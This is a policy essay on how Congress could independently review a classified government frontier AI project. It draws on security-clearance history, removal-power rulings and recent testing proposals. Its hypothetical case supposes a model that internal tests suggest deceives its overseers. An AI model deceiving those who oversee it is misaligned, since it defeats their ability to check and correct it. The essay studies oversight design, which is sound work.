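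A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. His lawyers had no clearances, so they could not see some of the evidence, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the decision four to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its majority cited defects of character and his associations, and said it had not relied on his opinion of the bomb.

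In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance, finding that the commission had broken its own rules.

The case shows that officials can use honest technical advice as evidence in a security case, even years later and under a different president. It also shows the danger of letting an agency judge the clearance of someone who advises it. Strauss had lost the argument within the AEC in 1949, and in 1954 he led the agency when it ruled on his opponent's clearance.

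Oppenheimer's hearing does not prove that dissent alone cost him his clearance. He had admitted lying to security officers, and the AEC brought no such case against the other members of its advisory committee who had given the same advice. He had also left the committee by then, and the agency was hardly using him, so the AEC did not silence a sitting reviewer. Rabi told the board that if the government no longer wanted to consult Oppenheimer, it could stop consulting him. The hearing probably made other scientists more cautious, but there is no good way to count the warnings they then withheld.

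### Clearances revoked by presidential order

Strauss had to hold a hearing, but in March 2025 President Trump acted by memorandum against 15 named people, whose access to secrets the White House called "no longer in the national interest". According to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*, they included New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents national security whistleblowers. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* notes that one of Zaid's clients had made the disclosures that led to Trump's first impeachment.

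Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reported that Zaid's lawyer later told judges he had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes him describing the revocation as "retribution". Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported that the government obeyed while it appealed, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again.

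Trump also issued orders against law firms that had opposed him or employed his critics. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's account of the appeal (2026), four district courts blocked the orders against four firms and restored their clearances. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the firms' cases and Zaid's on 14 May 2026. All three judges asked about the decision to restore the clearances, which suggests that even judges who dislike the orders may doubt that remedy.

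The government's lawyer said the President could revoke a clearance over race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and no court could review the decision, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer representing a Republican. The lawyer agreed that courts could not review that either, and named impeachment, elections and changes to the law as the only remedies, Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reported.

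The court had apparently not ruled by 19 November. Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, was still discussing that day what might follow a divided decision (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

These victories may not help an AI reviewer much. Trump's reasons were public, and in Zaid's case the government skipped the usual steps. An official who wanted to remove a critic quietly could instead open an ordinary investigation and cite a foreign relative or an unreported trip, and a court would then probably follow *Egan*.

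### Removing the members of a board

A president can also dismiss a reviewer without revoking their clearance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines secret counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy, is already close to being a cleared external review body. On 27 January 2025 it announced that the White House had dismissed its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two other members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. The dismissals left one part-time member on a board that needs three for a quorum. The White House gave no reason, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group.

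Felten and LeBlanc sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A D.C. Circuit panel suspended his ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The panel reasoned that only an explicit restriction in a statute could protect such officials, and that the board's statute had none, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a larger one.

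That case was *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Since 1935, the precedent *Humphrey's Executor* had let Congress protect members of such commissions from dismissal except for causes such as neglect of duty. The Court overruled it six to three on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the President must be able to dismiss anyone who leads an agency that uses that power. In the Court's view, the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

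The Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day and declined to define the limits of executive power. Justice Sotomayor predicted in dissent that the open questions would cause "chaos".

A body that only studied a government laboratory and reported on it would do none of the things that counted against the FTC. If it could also order a company to stop training a model, it would probably be exercising executive power, which would make its members easier to fire. Congress may therefore have to choose between a reviewer that can halt a contractor's work and one whose members the President cannot fire.

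Even a purely advisory body can't be sure of protection. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The privacy board's case could give a clearer answer, because the board advises and reports but does not regulate. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the dismissed members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent. Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause under which members served at the President's pleasure. These changes are decent evidence of what Congress meant, but a future AI law should state the protection against dismissal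 explicitly.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain agencies after *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before they act. Those rules make sense for a regulator that Congress fears a president will misuse, but they would be a mistake for a review body because a president could then silence it by leaving seats empty, as has happened at the nuclear safety board.

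### Pressure without a dismissal

Officials can weaken a review without removing anyone, and these methods are harder to challenge because they leave less evidence.

People who receive highly classified information often have to submit their later writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without that review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. An AI researcher might hesitate to join a safety review if it meant showing officials future papers on related subjects. Long delays would be especially harmful in a field where a paper can be out of date within months.

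An official can block a reviewer even more simply by refusing access on need-to-know grounds. The official withholds the training records but leaves the reviewer's clearance intact, so the reviewer has no revocation to appeal. The Energy Department refused the nuclear safety board in this way eight times in the first half of 2026.

Reviewers' career prospects may also limit their independence. Few experts qualify for an AI review, and many of them will want contracts from the same agencies or jobs at the same companies after it ends. Losing their clearance would exclude them from much of that work.

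The companies have reasons for caution too. According to Penton (2026), in *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week*, a federal judge in California held in August 2026 that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals panel in Washington ruled the next month that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models. Whichever court was right, a company that depends on government contracts might hesitate to lend an outspoken engineer to a review.

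### Remedies and their costs

Congress could make a reviewer's clearance last as long as the appointment and let officials withdraw it earlier only for listed reasons, such as spying or leaking. Both *Egan* and *Lee* leave some room for such a law, and the government's lawyer named new legislation as a remedy in May 2026. A president might still claim that the Constitution forbids such a law, and no court has settled how far Congress can go.

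A fixed term could also protect a real spy. Klaus Fuchs had official approval to work at Los Alamos while he was passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union. To address this risk, a law could permit a short emergency suspension and let the remaining members choose a cleared substitute, as JASON's members choose their colleagues. Officials would then gain little by suspending a critic, although they could still refuse the substitute a clearance.

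Written reasons and a right of appeal carry less constitutional risk, but they have a poor record of protecting clearance holders. Egan had both, but the Navy dismissed him before its appeals board had decided. Lee's appeal was still pending in 2018, four years after his second failed polygraph. Oppenheimer's hearing lasted weeks, but Strauss had helped to choose the board. Under the current rules, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so even a fair process can easily end in a revocation.

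Formal procedures at least make officials commit to a reason, and courts sometimes enforce those procedures. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to let certain dismissed intelligence officers appeal under the agencies' own rules, even though the order to dismiss them came from the top. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* quotes the court's view that past failures to follow the rules did not excuse future ones. The ruling concerned jobs, not clearances, and the government has asked the full court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*. An AI reviewer would need a fast appeal as much as the right to one, because if access stopped during a six-month appeal, the laboratory could finish training the model before the reviewer won.

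Having another agency sponsor reviewers' clearances would remove the conflict of interest in Oppenheimer's case. If the Energy Department cleared the people who reviewed a Pentagon laboratory, the laboratory's managers could not punish them directly. But the Pentagon would still decide what they needed to know unless a statute settled that in advance, and a president could overrule both departments. The sponsor would also need enough staff to run investigations for work it did not control, and more people would learn the programme's secrets.

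Congress would be a more independent sponsor. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress in this way, and the President cannot dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. A similar office for AI could question officials and report to the committees that fund the laboratory. It could not order the laboratory to stop, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Its staff would still need clearances from the executive branch, and being independent of the President would make it rely more on congressional leaders, who may want the programme to succeed as much as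 the President does.

A protected route for dissent is the safeguard with the fewest drawbacks. In 1949, members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee put their separate opinions in writing, so the commission knew exactly where they disagreed. A law could let any AI reviewer send a classified dissent directly to named congressional committees without the laboratory's permission, and forbid officials to cite the dissent in decisions about the reviewer's clearance. Some reviewers would use the route to continue an argument they had fairly lost, and each extra reader would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

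Federal law already prohibits agencies from revoking an employee's clearance as punishment for lawful whistleblowing, but appeals go to officials, and the law does not provide for judicial review. A reviewer who dissented would probably also need a lawyer who could see the evidence. Zaid did that kind of work until the President revoked his clearance, so any protection against revocation would also have to cover the reviewer's lawyer.

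## Which body could review a classified frontier AI effort

None of the four American bodies could review a classified frontier AI effort alone, and the reasons differ. The assessments below cover each body's normal powers and mention 2026 only where its position has changed.

| Body | Access | Competence | Independence | Authority | Reporting | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Strong: a legal right to be told | Good judges of officials, not of engineering | Free of the agency, loyal to its mission | Very strong, though *Chadha* would reduce it today | Frequent on open matters, rare on secret ones | 30 years, then abolition |
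| JASON | Excellent within the sponsor's question | Strong in physics, uneven in AI | Free conclusions, dependent money and agenda | None | Weak: the sponsor owns the report | 66 years, but its contract is in doubt |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Strong in law, poor in practice in 2026 | Strong: permanent engineers | Fairly strong | Can compel an answer, but not in its current state | Excellent until summer 2026 | 38 years, but four of five seats are empty |
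| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | Broad, but only with NASA's cooperation | Experienced, but missed the *Columbia* foam | Weak: NASA appoints and pays | None | Excellent: Congress and the public read the same report | 58 years, but NASA can replace its members |

The table leaves out speed. A body could do well on most of the tests and still learn of a fault only after the laboratory had deployed the model.

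### A hypothetical case with six weeks to act

In this invented case, a government laboratory is secretly training a frontier model. On day 1, internal tests suggest that the model deceives its overseers. Two testers put their worries in writing, but their managers think the tests were too artificial to mean much and plan to deploy the model inside the government on day 42. Suppose that a version of each historical body exists to review AI, with all its seats filled and all its members cleared.

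The Joint Committee would have a right to hear about the tests at once. But the managers might treat the testers' memo as internal advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission treated the Fermi reactor letter. If the committee again heard three weeks late, it would learn of the memo on about day 22. It could summon the laboratory's director to a closed hearing within days and threaten the next year's funding, but it would need a new law to forbid the model's use. Nobody outside the committee would hear anything. The review would fail for lack of competence, because the members would have no experts of their own to examine the test records and would have to choose between believing the director and believing the testers.

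A JASON review would fail at the first step, because JASON would hear of the tests only if the managers ordered a study. Their own judgement is in question, and with a deadline they have little reason to seek a second opinion. If they did, a few members might write a short letter report in time, but JASON could not require anything, and only the laboratory would be sure to read the letter.

The nuclear safety board would probably hear of the tests first, because an inspector based at the laboratory could learn of them within a week. The board's staff could demand the records and interview the testers. If the managers cooperated, the board might agree on a recommendation by day 14. Even if it skipped the 30 days for comments on a draft, the responsible official would have 45 days to reply, so the answer would be due on day 59, more than two weeks after the model went into use. The board could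 instead declare an imminent or severe threat, which would send the decision to the President, but it would have to base that claim on tests that experts dispute, and the President could still decide to go ahead. Congressional committees would hear of the recommendation, and the public could read any unclassified parts.

NASA's panel would probably learn of the problem too late. It meets once a quarter, so the chance that a meeting would fall within the six weeks is slightly less than half. Its members would mostly see what the managers chose to show them, and they could not demand the test records. If a tester approached them privately, they could warn the director and Congress. Otherwise, the matter might first appear in an annual report many months later. Congress would read that report, and the public might get an unclassified version.

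Giving any one body more money or power would not be enough. A Joint Committee with 50 engineers could read the test records, but one small group of legislators would again hold all the information. JASON could have a standing order to study the laboratory, but its members would still spend most of the year at their own jobs. If Congress cut the nuclear board's deadlines to a week, officials could ignore them unless someone who controlled their budget cared whether they complied. NASA's panel could gain the right to demand documents, but it would still need people in the building to learn which ones to ask for.

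### A board that can refuse permission

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features, but took no position on whether the project would be a good idea. Her proposals on internal warnings, pauses, auditing and a board with binding authority are the most relevant to outside review.

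Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time the project's effective compute grew by a set factor. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more computing. The paper gives the factors that companies used at the time to trigger their own tests: two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

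For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Engineers who disagreed with their managers could use a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the engineer's chain of command, reviews and decides the dispute, and the engineer can appeal. An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous could have a surrogate present the case. In the hypothetical case, the two testers would get a decision from people who did not manage them.

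Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would avoid the model while on duty. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board would hear about it within several more hours and make the final decision on whether to resume. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

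The project would define in advance which capabilities made a model too dangerous to develop further without new safeguards. Staff would have to report capabilities well below that level, so that leaders had some warning. The project would also set checkpoints before and after the main training run, before internal use, and before the model gained access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. The model could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

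This rule is demanding. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and she concludes that pauses are likely. A government that created the project to win a race might prefer to lower the standard of proof rather than pause.

She models the board's membership on the nuclear safety board's. But her board would have much more power, since it could forbid training at a new scale or block particular internal uses of a model. She would limit it as far as possible to technical safety and leave questions of strategy to others.

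Because the project would need the board's permission, empty seats could delay it. A president who wanted the model would have a reason to fill them, whereas the Energy Department has lost little from the nuclear board's vacancies. But the president might choose people who would always grant permission, and after *Slaughter* could probably dismiss any member who refused it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also counts the board among the project's leaders. Members who had approved a training run would find it awkward to call it a mistake later, so the project would still need an outside reviewer. She proposes an internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Both would help an outside reviewer, but they would work within the project.

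She usefully warns that experts chosen for their knowledge of AI may know little about catastrophic risk, citing a survey of 111 AI specialists, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in that field. JASON's 2017 study of AI illustrates the problem. She suggests recruiting from METR, Redwood Research and the Commerce Department's testing centre, among others, although the centre has since lost much of its independence.

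### Testing by federally funded research centres

A board also needs people to run tests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Iris Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to separate the secret testing of commercial models under Executive Order 14409 from the NSA's decision about them. The candidates are run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, and already do secret work on computer security or machine learning.

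The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the full plan, which has five steps:

1. The officials responsible under the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Pentagon gives an FFRDC a task order, and the developer gives the centre access.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated computing environment and keeps the full logs and code versions.
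4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report with its methods, its results and the model's limitations. For each standard, it reports that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA decides whether the model counts as a covered frontier model.

Liu estimates that the work would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for buildings, hiring and computing, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. If the Pentagon could not find the money, it could begin with a one-year pilot. Her staffing figures, which she calls very general and hypothetical, are about 20 to 30 staff-years for testing, 12 to 18 for secure computing, and 6 to 10 for writing reports. The total of 38 to 58 is less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Pentagon use at its FFRDCs.

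She expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. At her later annual cost, each would come to about $0.7 million to $3.3 million, which is at least three times the price of a typical JASON study but still much less than the cost of training a frontier model.

The plan's weakness is that the agencies sponsoring the testers would also make the decision. The Pentagon pays the centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the director who makes the decision works for the department that sponsors the testers. Liu argues that the centres have no stake in the result because AI developers do not pay them, but a centre that kept producing unwelcome results could lose its task orders, as JASON nearly did in 2019.

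Liu replies that the conflict shrinks when the evidence comes from outside the office that makes the decision. She concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks they would be a significant improvement. She is probably right about commercial models. An NSA director who overruled a finding that a model exceeded the threshold would at least leave a record of it. But that record would not restrain anyone unless people outside the Pentagon could read it.

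The conflict of interest would be much worse in a classified frontier AI effort. Liu compares her plan to FedRAMP, the federal programme in which accredited assessors test commercial cloud services and agencies then decide whether to accept the risk. Those agencies judge other people's products, but if the Pentagon trained its own model, it would be the developer, the testers' sponsor and the judge. Another department would have to sponsor the testing, or the centre would have to send its report to Congress and the Pentagon at the same time. The benchmarks would also have to change, because a test of hacking skill would not establish whether the model deceives its overseers.

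### Other recent proposals

The Federation has also published a rival plan, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which would avoid the Pentagon by creating a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department. A small version, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Carnegie Mellon's centre, which would be a model for a larger version, has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which could be longer than a training project.

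The Commerce Department would be more independent of a military laboratory, but not of the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed the new director of the department's AI testing centre, and that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that this centre test the most capable models before their public release. The tests would be mandatory and the centre would have access to classified computing, but it could only recommend changes. Developers would have to publish the findings and their responses. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

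Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could proceed if an understaffed reviewer did not finish in time, whereas under Hastings-Woodhouse's the project would have to wait. OpenAI would obviously benefit from its own plan, but a company can fairly object if a slow agency can hold up its product indefinitely. The mandatory test would not apply to a government laboratory that never planned a public release. OpenAI's call for certified assessors to examine powerful models in internal use is more relevant to secret work.

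*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the best trigger for a report. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" containing its claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then order developers to improve their safety and security. If a law extended this rule to secret projects, the managers in the hypothetical case could not delay their report until they had settled whether the tests were artificial. A test that suggests deception weakens the claim that people can control the model, even if the test later turns out to have been artificial.

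*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a similar measure that Congress has considered, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. But the department might not know that a secret laboratory existed. De Mooy also points out that the United States has long published some technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A law could likewise state publicly when a secret laboratory must stop and report, without revealing the tests used.

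Other proposals address problems closer to the public. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* reported on a bill that followed a series of technology outages. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose their own.

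### A combined design

The hypothetical case needs people who notice the problem early, a board that can demand an answer, scientists who can give a second opinion, and legislators who can act on what they hear. Congress could create all four by drawing on the older bodies and the recent proposals.

The permanent staff would work inside the laboratory all year, but the board would employ them. They would see test results, checkpoints and raw monitoring logs as the laboratory produced them. The U.S. Code requires the nuclear safety board to review the design of a new plant before construction begins, and the AI staff could similarly read the plan for a training run before the run started. A statute would have to define their review as an official task and entitle them to all safety-relevant information, so that managers could not withhold it on need-to-know grounds.

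Reviewers would also need clearances before training began. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Board on Radiation and Worker Health* offers a model. Under it, the Secretary of Energy must let that board's members, staff and contractors apply for clearances, and should decide within 180 days of a completed application. That is more than four times the six weeks in the hypothetical case.

Pay would be a serious problem. According to the Federation's plan for a national AI laboratory, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum for most government workers, and senior researchers receive at least five times as much. Congress could give the board special pay rules, or the board could hire through an FFRDC that it sponsored. A team of 40 to 60 people might cost $20 million to $50 million a year, about as much as Liu's testers, though her estimate is for separate evaluations and is only a rough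 guide to the cost of continuous work.

The board would use the staff's evidence to make findings, which a named official would have to answer within, say, seven days. The laboratory could not start the next stage of training, use the model or give it new access until the official answered. The statute would impose this pause, so the board's members would not be ordering anyone to stop, which might help them keep their protection against dismissal. No court has tested that argument since *Slaughter*.

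An agency can answer a safety warning promptly and still not act on it. In 2024 the nuclear safety board warned that nobody had checked whether faults running through an underground weapons laboratory in Nevada could move in an earthquake. If they did, falling equipment might set off an experimental package of explosives and nuclear material. That December, the Energy Department replied that it planned to investigate. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* reported in 2026 that the department had still taken no substantive action, according to the board. An answer about an AI model should therefore include specific steps and dates, and the resident staff should check them.

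An AI statute should also not copy the clause in the U.S. Code that lets the Secretary of Energy report that a nuclear safety recommendation is impracticable for budgetary reasons. A laboratory could make the same claim about almost any recommended pause.

The board could authorise its senior staff in advance to issue findings when vacancies leave it without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board did something similar after regaining its quorum in January, when it said that its regional directors could keep using their delegated powers if it lost the quorum again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). The AI statute should explicitly permit this delegation, and Congress should fund the board separately from the laboratory.

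The scientific panel would give a second opinion when the staff and the laboratory disagreed. It would also check the staff themselves, because people who work alongside engineers for years may adopt their assumptions. Its members would choose their successors, as JASON's do, but Congress would pay for the panel directly and let it pick its own questions. JASON used to spend about $6.6 million a year, so $7 million a year is a reasonable first guess. A few members at a time would have to be available at short notice, since a panel that met only in summer would miss most emergencies. Recruiting members would be hard because nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026).

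Finally, the laboratory would have to report any incident to Congress within 24 hours, and the board would send Congress its findings and the official replies. These reports should go to the intelligence and armed services committees in both chambers rather than to a single committee, because the Joint Committee's monopoly on information probably made it a less critical overseer. These committees would need a few cleared technical staff and the power to withhold money for the next large training run.

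The yearly intelligence authorisation act could contain this duty if an intelligence agency ran the laboratory. The version the House intelligence committee approved in July would increase spending on frontier AI for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It would also bar intelligence agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. A ban on hiding safety findings would go well with that clause. If the Pentagon ran the laboratory, the duty would have to go in the defence authorisation act.

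In the hypothetical case, the resident staff would see the test results on day 1 and the committees would receive notice by day 2. The board might issue a finding by day 10, and the director's answer would be due on day 17. If the director replied that the tests were artificial, members of the scientific panel could examine the records and report by about day 30. The committees would then have 12 days to question the director before the model went into use.

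The director could still go ahead on day 42, but by then would have signed an explanation, and the legislators who control the laboratory's budget would have heard from experts who did not work for the laboratory. The design would fail if the President kept the whole programme from the committees or withdrew the reviewers' clearances. It would cost roughly $27 million to $57 million a year, not counting the board's own office and the committees' staff.

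### The programme's objections

The managers of a secret programme would probably object first that giving more people access means more leaks. The combined design would add perhaps 100 people to an effort that might have only a few hundred core researchers. Legislators have leaked nuclear secrets before, as the CIA complained in the 1950s. But the spy Klaus Fuchs worked inside the programme and would have had the same access with or without outside review.

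The design can limit what each person could leak. The resident staff would use the laboratory's computers and take nothing home. Panel members would see only the records they needed to answer their question, and the notices to Congress could describe a model's behaviour without explaining how the laboratory trained it. Congress would still have to accept the risk that a leaked notice could reveal a weakness to an enemy.

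Delay is a harder objection to answer if a foreign rival is close behind. Most of the review would happen while the laboratory kept working, and an official who answered a finding within a day would delay the work by only a day. But when the reviewers' worries are justified, the project may need to stop for months, and no procedure can make that pause short. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this, predicting that a careful project would have to pause.

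How much a pause would set a country back depends on the size of its lead and on whether the model is usable. A six-week pause matters little to a country that is a year ahead, and an agency cannot safely rely on a model that may be deceiving it. Deciding whether to pause is much harder if the lead is only a few weeks. The reviewers have no special knowledge of foreign laboratories and should not make that decision for the government. They should describe the danger as accurately as they can and leave the President and Congress to weigh it against the danger of falling behind.

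Another objection is that outside reviewers make it less clear who is responsible. If a board approves a model that later causes harm, the managers can blame the board. The Energy Department makes a related argument for keeping the final decision about its nuclear plants. The objection applies to Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which would give permission, but less to a board that only issues findings, because an official still makes the decision and signs the reasons for it.

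The resident staff could also blur responsibility, though less obviously, by helping to fix the faults they find. The laboratory's engineers would naturally ask for that help, and the staff would later have to judge their own repair. A strict rule would let them explain the fault but not design the remedy. The laboratory would lose some expert help, and an emergency might require an exception, in which case the scientific panel should check the repair.

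The last objection, raised by the programme's critics as well as its managers, is that a weak reviewer may be worse than none because people relax when they hear that someone independent has looked. In discussing the White House's early plans for testing commercial models, Hatheway wrote that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. NASA's panel prematurely reassured people in this way about the shuttle contract in 1996. Secrecy would make the problem worse, since outsiders might hear the verdict without seeing any of the evidence.

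Reviewers can reduce this risk by stating exactly what they have not checked. Each report should list what they asked for, what they received and what the laboratory refused, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. Reviewers should also be free to use Liu's "undetermined" verdict, and should never certify a model as safe in general. Legislators who read "undetermined" every month may stop noticing it, so the statute could require a hearing after, say, two such verdicts in a row. It could also forbid the laboratory from describing its work as independently reviewed while the resident staff lack access or the board lacks a quorum.
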